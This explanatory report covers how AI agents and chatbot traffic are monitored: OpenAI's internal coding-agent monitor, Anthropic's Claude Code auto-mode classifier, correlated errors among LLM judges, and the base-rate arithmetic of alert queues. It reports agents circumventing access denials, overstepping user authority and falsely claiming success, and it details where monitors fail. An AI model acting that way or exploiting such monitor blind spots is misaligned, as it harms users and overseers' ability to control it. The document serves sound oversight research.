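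Human reviewers can open a prompt only if the system has flagged it or if it belongs to a potentially abusive pattern. They retrieve it by its request number, from a secured workstation, after a team manager has approved the access. Reviewers for models running in the European Economic Area are also located there. These limits protect customers who have done nothing wrong, but they also prevent reviewers from browsing unflagged traffic and finding something the software missed.

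Microsoft doesn't store prompts for reviewers when it has exempted a customer from human review, but software may still examine the prompts as they arrive. If the software detects signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review. A restriction may therefore rest on an automated judgment that nobody at Microsoft can check against the original conversation.

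### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

Microsoft's account gives no figures for how many cases reach a person. OpenAI has released some for a different system, which monitors the coding agents its employees use. These agents can reach some of the company's internal systems, inspect the code behind some safeguards, and in some cases try to change that code. IT Brief UK reported the details in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (March 2026).

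At the time, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most capable models. It reviewed full sessions after they ended, including all messages, the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. It gave each suspicious case a category and a severity, and alerted staff. OpenAI said that the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that the rest came mainly from custom or local setups.

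One of the researchers behind the system wrote that the more severe cases go to human review within 30 minutes. IT Brief UK instead describes the half-hour as the time the monitor takes to review a finished session. In both accounts, the agent has already finished acting by the time the review is done.

In five months the monitor processed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 led to moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for people to read each one properly. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI keeps for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, in which an AI system would knowingly work against the people in charge of it. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, about one session in 20,000 led to a moderate-severity alert, and the unmonitored 0.1% would amount to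 as many as 20,000 sessions. These sessions came from unusual setups, so they may not resemble the others.

Most of the problems the monitor found involved overeager agents. After a system denied it access, one agent tried several times to get around the restriction before settling on a permitted method. OpenAI traced this to the wording of its instructions to the agent and changed them. Similar incidents became rarer but didn't stop.

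Alert counts don't measure how much misconduct the monitor missed, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the false-negative rate on real traffic. It did report that the monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported through internal channels, along with others that might have gone unnoticed. A reader of the announcement objected that this is a low bar and asked how OpenAI tested the monitor against behaviour designed to avoid detection. The objection is a good one, because employees report what they notice, which tends to be the conspicuous cases that a monitor ought to find easily.

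The researcher replied that an agent would first have to come up with such behaviour, and that the monitor should for now be able to detect the planning in the agent's written reasoning. Testing the monitor against harder opposition was still a high priority. The reply holds only if the written reasoning is a faithful record, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that developers now find such logs less dependable as evidence. OpenAI also cited the monitor's perfect score in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but said the test was in several ways easier for the monitor than real work.

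### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published error rates for a monitor that checks an agent's actions before they run. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and people stop paying close attention after enough of them. Some users turned the requests off altogether. In March, Anthropic introduced auto mode as an alternative, in which a classifier decides in the user's place (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026).

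Claude Code allows most actions without sending them to a classifier. It allows tools that can't change anything, such as those for searching and reading files, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later. The classifier, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 model with special instructions, checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The model first runs as a fast filter that gives a one-token answer, block or allow, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is block, the model examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

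When the final decision is to block an action, the software tells the agent why, and the agent usually finds a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user how to proceed. If no user is present, it ends the process.

The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes what the tools return, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic restored this material, the classifier got worse at catching agents that overstepped. The classifier missed the fewest cases when Anthropic also removed the user's messages, but it then blocked actions that the user had plainly asked for. Under the chosen design, if the agent cancels a job that the user never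 named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

OpenAI's monitor reads the agent's reasoning, while Anthropic's classifier ignores it. There is a case for using both, because an agent can break a rule even when its reasoning looks innocent, and actions that look harmless one by one may have a purpose that only the reasoning reveals.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. To measure misses, it used 52 real cases in which an agent tried to go beyond what the user wanted, taken from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. It also generated 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company.

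| | False-positive rate, real traffic | False-negative rate, real overstepping | False-negative rate, artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through about one in nine of the overstepping actions that the fast filter had caught. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", but it is uncertain because it is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also include only overstepping that somebody or something noticed.

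In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treats this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It considers auto mode a substantial improvement on having no checks, but arguably worse for someone who reads every request carefully.

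An outside test had much worse results, if a second-hand summary is accurate. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (19.8%). The rates in the summary imply that about 51 of the misses never reached the classifier, because they belonged to categories Claude Code allows automatically. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions it did judge. The testers built their scenarios to put pressure on the system, so the figures don't give a miss rate for ordinary work, but they suggest that the rate depends heavily on which cases a tester chooses.

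### Comparing the classifier with people

By August 2026 users were approving 97% of requests, and Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team subscriptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with an experiment. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

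The gap is very wide, but the test set-up may explain some of it. The testers had none of their own code at stake, so they may have been less careful than an engineer at work. A clearly dangerous command is also easier for the classifier to judge than the unclear questions of consent behind most of its earlier misses.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own mode. Someone working on a live database may well prefer to approve commands by hand, which would make the manual sessions look worse even if both methods worked equally well.

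Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions to test the classifier. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure combines attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic and a separate set it had withheld.

The firm Trajectory Labs ran another test, in which none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. The test provides little evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the same models ran without it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

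### Monitors that make the same mistakes

A GPT model monitored OpenAI's agents, and a Claude model judges Claude's commands. Models from the same family learn from much the same text, so they may misunderstand a situation in the same way. If an agent mistakes a shared server for a private one, a similar monitor may make the same mistake and fail to flag a command that wipes it. Such errors are correlated, meaning they fall on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

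Hossain, Yousefi and Lim measured such correlations in a related task in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). They had language models choose the better of two answers and compared the choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, each chose correctly 91–93% of the time. Yet they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If two judges each err in 8% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong in about 5% of cases, so when one errs, the other does too about 60% of the time.

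The paper converts the correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When the three leading models acted as judges, the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Agreement among three such monitors is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent ones.

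A varied panel is not always better. In the same comparisons, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of eleven models, five of them small, was right 91.5% of the time, even though it counted as 3.8 independent judges. On a set of comparisons about safety, the leading models' individual accuracy fell to 71% and their errors were still strongly correlated. The mixed panel's majority vote was slightly more accurate than theirs on this set (71.3% against 68.0%), but with only 300 comparisons, that difference could be chance.

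Evidence is mixed on whether using a monitor from another company reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher error correlations between models from the same developer, and also between models that were individually accurate. Hossain and colleagues, testing newer models on a different task, found almost the same correlation between models from different companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and small ones was much lower, at 0.07.

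This gives some support to OpenAI's approach. Another reader had asked the OpenAI researcher whether a model working against the company would report itself. The researcher accepted the concern and said that several monitors, some of them older models, check every session. The researcher still thought the strongest model was the best main monitor for now, because the usual problem was an agent going too far to finish its task.

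A layered design also works less well when its models make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared cheap, specialised grading models with language models. It found that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised model, even when given more computation, so layering the two kinds of model gained little. The study covered only two specialised models, and both did grading, not live monitoring.

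People and software can also miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands. The testers caught six of those, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's.

A model may also judge its own work leniently because of where the work appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code and then rate it, either in the same conversation or in a new one where the code was in the user's message. In a new conversation, the probability that a randomly chosen working piece of code was rated higher than a randomly chosen faulty one was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated the code in a later turn of the same conversation and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as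 likely to approve code that followed a hostile instruction.

The bias appeared in all ten models that Khullar and colleagues tested, though not in every task, and longer reasoning did not consistently reduce it. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect by itself. A provider can avoid most of the problem by running the monitor in a fresh conversation, but it may not realize this is necessary. Developers often test monitors on fixed collections of work by people or other models, where the bias is weak or absent. To get a realistic error rate for a model that checks itself, they have to test it on actions it has just taken.

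## False positives, false negatives and the rarity of violations

Anthropic's two-step classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. The share of its blocks that are mistakes also depends on how common harmful calls are. If one call in ten is harmful, most blocks will be correct, but if one in 100,000 is harmful, nearly all of the same classifier's blocks will be wrong. To predict what a reviewer will find in the queue, an organisation needs the base rate of violations as well as the detector's error rates.

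### From error rates to precision

If a chatbot service has 1,000,000 interactions a day and 100 of them are violations, the base rate is 0.01%. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 90 of the violations and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless interactions.

| | Violations | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
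| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are real, a precision of 0.9%. A reviewer who opens alerts at random will see roughly 111 false ones for every real one.

If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = bs / [bs + (1 − b)f]

This is Bayes' rule applied to alerts. The top line is the share of all interactions that are violations and trigger an alert, and the bottom line is the share that trigger an alert for any reason. The rule is easier to use with odds:

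odds of a violation after an alert = odds before the alert × s / f

In the example, s / f is 90, so an alert raises the odds of a violation from 1:9,999 to about 1:111. The alert is strong evidence, but violations are so rare that the interaction is still probably harmless.

Better sensitivity hardly changes this. A detector that caught all 100 violations would have a precision of 1.0% instead of 0.9%. The false-positive rate matters far more:

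| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision at 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

For half of the alerts to be real, the detector can flag only about one harmless interaction in 11,000. Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector gets right, does not reflect this difficulty. The detector in the example classifies about 99% of interactions correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify about 99.99% correctly.

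Precision therefore falls as a service gets safer. If new safeguards cut violations from 100 a day to 50 and the detector stays the same, precision drops to about 0.45% and the reviewers' work gets more tedious.

### Axelsson's argument

The argument is well known in computer security. Axelsson's 2000 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied Bayes' rule to software that looks for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore how rare something is when judging what a positive test means. Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen workstations, which might produce 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 0.002% of records belonged to an intrusion.

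Stefan Axelsson's study of intrusion detection considered a site that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. Even if a detector flagged all 20, it would need a false-positive rate of 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With the same false-positive rate and a more realistic sensitivity of 70%, 58% would be real. Axelsson then grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each and considered a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The site would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so only around 2% of its alarms would be real. He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system, and that people should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect, not with the number of harmless events.

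When Axelsson compared published test results with this standard, every anomaly detector had a false-positive rate at least ten times too high. Some detectors that matched activity against known attacks came close to meeting it. He acknowledged that his base rates were assumptions. His evidence on how many false alarms people tolerate came from places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run the experiments in computer security. Operators in those studies seemed to lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. Two decades later, Erbacher (2022) found in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the argument still held, and that people in the field still had no clear idea how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

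It is also easy to read too much into the absence of an alert. In the chatbot example, an unflagged interaction has a 99.999% probability of being harmless, but that probability was already 99.99% before anyone ran the detector. The figure is high almost entirely because violations are rare, and it would be nearly as high with a very poor detector.

### A school service with 0.6% precision

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MagicSchool AI, whose products serve millions of teacher and student messages a month. The company uses language models to check its chatbots' answers for failures such as mishandled crises, flattery and text that breaks off. These checks run after the event and direct analysts to possible product faults, while a separate system moderates conversations in real time. Over six months, the checks flagged about 140,000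 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second language model did not corroborate 94% of those failures.

The team measured precision on 2,482 artificial test cases. The 21 evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct, a precision of 0.6%. The team then chose a judge model separately for each evaluator and reworded many of the instructions so that only clear failures counted. For most evaluators, it also ran the same judge several times and raised a main alert only if every run failed the answer. After these changes, the evaluators raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct (48.9%).

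The number of correct flags also rose, which a stricter threshold on the old scores could not have achieved. But the team tuned the evaluators on the same cases it used to measure them, and it audited the two sets of flags by different methods. It checked for misses only with 570 deliberately blatant failures. The new evaluators caught all of them, but the team did not measure how often they miss moderate or borderline failures. Rohlfs and colleagues say that requiring every run to agree would be wrong for front-line moderation, where a missed case can reach a child.

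### Why precision does not travel

If a vendor tests the detector from the chatbot example on 1,000 violations and 1,000 harmless interactions, it will catch 900 violations and raise ten false alerts. The vendor can then truthfully advertise a precision of 98.9%, even though the customer will see a precision of 0.9% in use.

*HALLMARK* (2026) recalculates precision in this way for tools that check whether the references in academic papers exist. If 2% of references are fabricated, only 4.0% of those flagged by GPT-5.1 are fabricated. By the odds formula, the model is only about twice as likely to flag a fabricated reference as a genuine one. The tools' ranking by precision depends on s / f, so it stays the same at any base rate. A buyer can therefore use a balanced test to tell which of two detectors will have the higher precision, but not what share of the alerts will be real.

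Detectors can fall short even when the base rate is much higher than 0.01%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested language models as monitors that judge behaviour from an unfinished record of it. At an assumed base rate of 8%, no model both caught at least 75% of the unethical cases and achieved a precision of at least 70%. A monitor that caught exactly 75% would need a false-positive rate of no more than about 2.8% to reach that precision.

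The base rate also depends on what counts as a case. If the chatbot's 1,000,000 interactions form 100,000 conversations of ten messages, and each violation falls in a different conversation, then 0.1% of conversations contain one. A detector with the same two error rates per conversation would have a precision of 8%, but those rates are harder to achieve for a whole conversation. If the service flags every conversation that contains a flagged message, and errors on separate messages are independent, about 10% of harmless conversations will trigger an alert. Assessing whole conversations therefore improves precision only if the detector can use the context to tell which messages are harmless.

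### What ten reviewers can find

At five minutes per alert, 10,089 alerts take 841 hours to read, which is a day's work for about 105 people on eight-hour shifts. If the service has ten reviewers, they can read 960 alerts a day. If they pick alerts at random, they will read about 9.5% of those that flag actual violations and find about nine of the day's 100 violations. The detector and reviewers together therefore have a sensitivity of about 9%, compared with 90% for the detector alone.

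The remaining 9,129 alerts are added to the backlog each day. After 30 days it holds about 274,000 alerts, or 285 days' work for the whole team. If the reviewers work through the queue in order of arrival, they will soon be reading about events from months ago. Otherwise, the service has to discard most alerts unread.

The way sessions are ranked for review can greatly affect how many problems reviewers find. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied AI agents that report success on tasks they have not completed. It ranked agent sessions by suspicion and assumed that people would read the top 10%. If a small, cheap classifier ranked the sessions, reviewers would find 72% of the false successes, and half of the sessions they read would be false alarms. If the best language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked them, reviewers would find 13%, little better than the 10% they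 would find by random selection.

If someone could rank the chatbot's alerts as well as that classifier ranked the sessions, the ten reviewers would find about 65 violations a day instead of nine. That may be unrealistic. One detector has already flagged these alerts, so the harmless ones tend to resemble violations and are harder to separate out.

### Adding a second detector

Suppose the service adds a second detector that examines only what the first one flagged. It keeps 90% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones.

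| | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Sensitivity | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 90% | 105 |
| Both detectors | 81 | 200 | 29% | 81% | 3 |

The second detector loses nine violations, but three reviewers are now enough to read every alert. They will see 81 violations, whereas ten reviewers working at random saw nine. When reviewers are scarce, a less sensitive system can therefore find many more violations.

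The calculation assumes that the second detector's rates of 90% and 2% hold for the cases that the first detector has flagged. Rates measured on ordinary traffic carry over to those cases only if the two detectors' verdicts are independent, both among violations and among harmless cases. If both detectors react to the word "kill", for example, both will flag a harmless message about killing a computer process. If the second detector keeps 20% of the false alerts instead of 2%, about 2,000 of them will remain and precision will be only 4%. Correlated misses do less damage in this arrangement, because a violation that the first detector has missed can't be lost again, so sensitivity may stay above 81%. They matter more when a service flags anything that either detector flags, because it then relies on each detector to catch what the other misses.

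Two language models are unlikely to meet this condition, given the shared errors that Hossain and colleagues measured. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, whereas independent errors would have implied more than 99.9%. People often disagree about such sentences too, so the exact figure won't carry over to a live monitor.

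Repeated alerts about one user raise the same difficulty. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting for further signals before acting, because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector pointless. Suppose one user in 10,000 is a persistent offender, and the detector flags 90% of an offender's messages and 1% of anyone else's. The chance that the user is an offender is 0.9% after one flagged message and 45% after two in a row. The 45% figure is correct only if the detector's errors on a harmless user's messages are independent, and they may not be, since a crime novelist may trigger it every evening for the same innocent reason. Waiting also doesn't stop a user who can do harm with a single message.

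### When a mostly false queue is worth reading

Low precision doesn't by itself make an alert worthless. Let c be the cost of a review, L the loss that the review averts if the case is a violation, and p the probability that it is one. The expected benefit is pL, so a review is worthwhile when

p > c / L

If a review costs $5 and catching a violation prevents a $2,000 loss, an alert is worth reviewing when it has more than a 0.25% chance of being correct. The chatbot's alerts have an average precision of 0.9%, more than three times that cut-off. Reviewing all 10,089 would cost about $50,000 a day and prevent $180,000 in losses, even though 99% of the alerts are false.

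This is a case of the rule in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that means treating a case as something it probably isn't. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank must approve or refuse a credit-card payment of x dollars. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses x, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of x. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $5,000 payment if it exceeds about 2%.

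The cut-off applies to each alert, so many alerts may not be worth opening even when the average alert is. Suppose the 5,000 lowest-scoring alerts in the chatbot's queue contain only five violations. Reviewing them would cost $25,000 and prevent $10,000 in losses, so the service should raise its threshold to exclude them. With only ten reviewers, it should start with the alerts that have the highest expected loss, and it will run out of time long before it reaches the 0.25% cut-off. By the same calculation, hiring another reviewer would be worthwhile even if alerts were picked at random, since the reviewer would cost $480 a day for 96 reviews and prevent about $1,700 in losses.

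The rule requires scores that are real probabilities. Elkan also showed how to correct a score when the base rate changes. If a classifier was trained on data that was half violations, and its scores were accurate on that data, a score of 99% corresponds to about a 1% probability of a violation in the chatbot's traffic. The correction assumes that violations and harmless messages each look the same in service as they did in training.

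The dollar figures are harder to defend than the arithmetic. L is the loss that the review prevents, so it is zero if the harm is over before anyone reads the alert, and it shrinks if reviewers miss some violations. The $5 covers wages, but not the loss of privacy for the 9,999 people whose harmless conversations a stranger reads, or the harm to those the service then wrongly bans. An organisation that counts only its own costs will set the threshold lower than its users would want, at least for violations that hurt the organisation more than anyone else.

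### One threshold for unequal harms

An average loss of $2,000 can conceal very different violations. Suppose that 99 of the day's 100 violations are spam or petty abuse, each worth $100 to prevent, and one is a credible plan to hurt someone, worth $190,100 to prevent. The average is still $2,000, but if a review costs $5, the right cut-off is a 5% probability for the minor violations and about 0.003% for the serious one. A single threshold of 0.25% sends reviewers many minor cases that are not worth their time. It also excludes a conversation with a 0.1% chance of being the serious case, even though the expected loss is $190.

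The service therefore needs a separate probability for each kind of violation, rather than a single "harmfulness" score. It can then compare each probability with its own cut-off or rank all alerts by probability times loss. At MagicSchool, Rohlfs and colleagues used separate evaluators. Those for the most critical failures had to catch every blatant test case, while the team could accept a lower detection rate from the others.

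The rule becomes unusable for extreme harms. If preventing a violation were worth $1,000,000, the cut-off would be 0.0005%. The chatbot's unflagged interactions have a 0.001% chance of being violations, so if all those violations were this severe, the rule would require people to read every conversation. No service could afford that, and few users would accept it. The organisation then has to set the limit based on privacy and budget, and it should say so instead of presenting its threshold as the output of a formula.

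### Who gets the false alerts

An overall false-positive rate of 1% can be an average of quite different rates for different groups of people. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence on offensive-language classifiers. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all of them. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators on five English dialects. One filter's rate of blocking harmless prompts was 28 percentage points higher for Chicano English than for standard American English.

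Suppose a tenth of the chatbot's interactions come from speakers of one dialect, that violations are as rare among them as among other users, and that their false-positive rate is twice as high. If the overall false-positive rate is still 1%, the rate is about 1.8% for the dialect speakers and 0.9% for everyone else. The dialect speakers will get 18% of the false alerts, and an alert about one of them is half as likely to be real (0.5% against 1.0%). A dialect speaker who sends ten harmless messages a day will collect about five false alerts a month, compared with fewer than three for other users. If the service treats repeated alerts as a sign of guilt, it will turn a moderate difference in error rates into a larger difference in who is suspected.

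Changing the threshold won't necessarily close a gap in false-positive rates between groups. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that one toxicity model had a higher false-positive rate for African American English than for standard American English at every threshold except the extremes. Separate thresholds could equalise the rates, but the service would have to know or guess each user's group, and a higher threshold for one group would let through more real violations from that group.

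The training labels are part of the problem. When Sap and colleagues told annotators what dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators became significantly less likely to call it offensive. If a company tests its detector against labels from annotators who misread the dialect, false alarms will count as correct, and the measured gap between dialects will be smaller than the real one.

Test sets can also exaggerate gaps between groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) examined statements about different groups rather than by them. One model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the comparison used the same sentences with only the group's name changed, GLM's excess false positive rate for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of its 13 false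 positives involved slurs that members of the group had reclaimed, and the test contained such items for only some groups. The raw gap therefore should not be attributed entirely to the group's name, but the detector still flags people who use reclaimed words.

The gaps in missed hate speech mostly remained after the same control, so some groups also get less protection from abuse. A detector that relies on offensive words tends to make both kinds of error. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives the example of a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The statement contains no slur, and one of the models passed it as acceptable. Organisations seldom have the figures to tell whether their error rates differ between groups. Rohlfs and colleagues, for instance, did not break down their error rates by demographic group, and they note that their evaluators of writing style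 could disadvantage pupils who are still learning English.

### What an alert count means in a compliance report

A company may want to report that its detector flagged 1% of interactions last month, or that alerts fell by half. Neither figure establishes how many violations took place. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, who work at the image-sharing platform Pinterest, give the relation in a form that fits any detector:

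share flagged = sb + f(1 − b)

When violations are rare, most flags are false positives. In the chatbot example, the detector flags 1.009% of interactions, about a hundred times the true violation rate of 0.01%. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the flags are false when the violation rate is also 0.1%.

The alert count also barely responds to changes in the number of violations. If violations doubled to 200 a day, alerts would rise from 10,089 to 10,178. Nobody would notice, because chance alone moves the number of false alerts by about 100 from one day to the next. But if the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%, perhaps because users started discussing a violent new film, the service would get 1,000 extra alerts a day with no extra violations. When measured violations rise unexpectedly at Pinterest, staff rerun the labelling on the same items and have experts check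 the most influential ones before accepting the rise as real.

A small number of alerts is not good evidence of compliance either. A detector that catches 10% of violations and flags 0.001% of harmless interactions would raise about 20 alerts a day on the chatbot's traffic and miss 90 violations. Changes to a detector can also affect the results more than any change in the service. At MagicSchool, flags fell from 4,002 to 88 on the same set of test cases. On another occasion, a vendor upgraded the judge model and the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Analysts had to confirm that the answers had not become worse.

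The distortion can be large for common problems too. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used language models to search British police logs for signs of vulnerability such as substance misuse. The models flagged substance misuse in 12.8% of the records, but human review and a statistical correction lowered the estimate to 5.0%. The correction relied on a single reviewer, so the 5.0% figure is also uncertain.

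Reporting only the violations that reviewers have confirmed excludes most false alerts, but it makes the count depend on staffing. The chatbot's ten reviewers, choosing alerts at random, confirm about nine violations a day, and twenty would confirm about 17. A regulator who compared the two figures without knowing the number of reviewers might conclude that the service had become twice as dangerous. If the reviewers are right, nine is a minimum for the day's violations. To estimate the actual total of 100, the company also needs evidence about unopened alerts and the interactions the detector never flagged.

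## Finding out what the alerts miss

An alert log includes verdicts only on the cases the detector flagged, so it can't be used to count the violations the detector missed. In the example of the chatbot with 1,000,000 interactions a day, the day's log holds 10,089 alerts, of which 90 are real. The log would look almost the same whether the detector had missed ten violations (a sensitivity of 90%) or 10,000 (a sensitivity of under 1%).

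Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose blood test result exceeds a threshold, so they learn little about cancer in men below it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only the positive results makes a test's sensitivity look too high. If nobody checks any negative results, the apparent sensitivity is 100%.

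An empty log can be just as misleading. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic check that could block a release flagged none of 100 test conversations, but people who read all of them confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as mishandled order confirmations. This was partly because the check ignored the scores a language model gave each conversation, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the model noted a suspected bug in 125. The study comes from the small company that runs the agent, and a program generated the conversations, so the figures are weak evidence about other services.

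### Reading a random sample

The simplest remedy is to have people read a random sample of unflagged interactions. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of the chatbot's 989,911 unflagged interactions and find no violations. If a share p of unflagged interactions were violations, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound on p. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this bound at roughly 3/n after n clean cases.

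A bound of 0.1% allows up to about 990 missed violations a day, when the true number is ten. Since the detector caught 90, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 8% to 100%. The ten reviewers would need three full days to check the sample, and the result is predictable because, with ten misses a day, the sample has only a 3% chance of containing even one. Even with 100 misses a day, it would contain none about three times in four.

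To lower the bound to ten misses a day, the reviewers would need about 300,000 clean interactions, but if there were ten misses that day, a sample of that size would probably contain about three of them. They could instead read 100 interactions a day, which takes one person a little over eight hours. A year of clean samples would lower the bound to about 81 misses a day, but this would be an average over a year in which the detector and its users had probably changed.

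Random samples are much better at finding large gaps than small ones. If the detector were missing 5,000 violations a day, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 15. A service that has never read its unflagged traffic should probably start with a random sample, even though it won't precisely measure how often rare misses occur.

Language models can label far larger samples. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues use them to label between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for a typical policy, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. Experts label a reference set to test the model, and people recheck a random part of each day's sample. For the chatbot, however, the labelling model's false positives would outnumber the violations that the alerts missed. If it wrongly labelled one harmless interaction in 1,000 as a violation, a sample of 100,000 unflagged interactions would produce about 100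 false positives and one real violation. People could reread those 101 interactions, but they would not see any violation that the labelling model had also missed, and language models often make the same errors as one another.

The service needs to sample whole accounts as well as individual messages, because a reviewer who drew just one message from the three-evening conversation would pass it.

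### Sampling near the threshold

Missed violations are unlikely to be spread evenly over the unflagged traffic. Many will have scores just short of the threshold, and reviewers who concentrate on those scores will find more of them. To draw conclusions about all traffic from an uneven sample, the team gives each case a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a system that passes low-risk business content automatically and audits part of it, estimates the false-negative rate as

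Σ wᵢ over the violations found among passed items / Σ wᵢ over all violations found

where wᵢ is the weight of item i.

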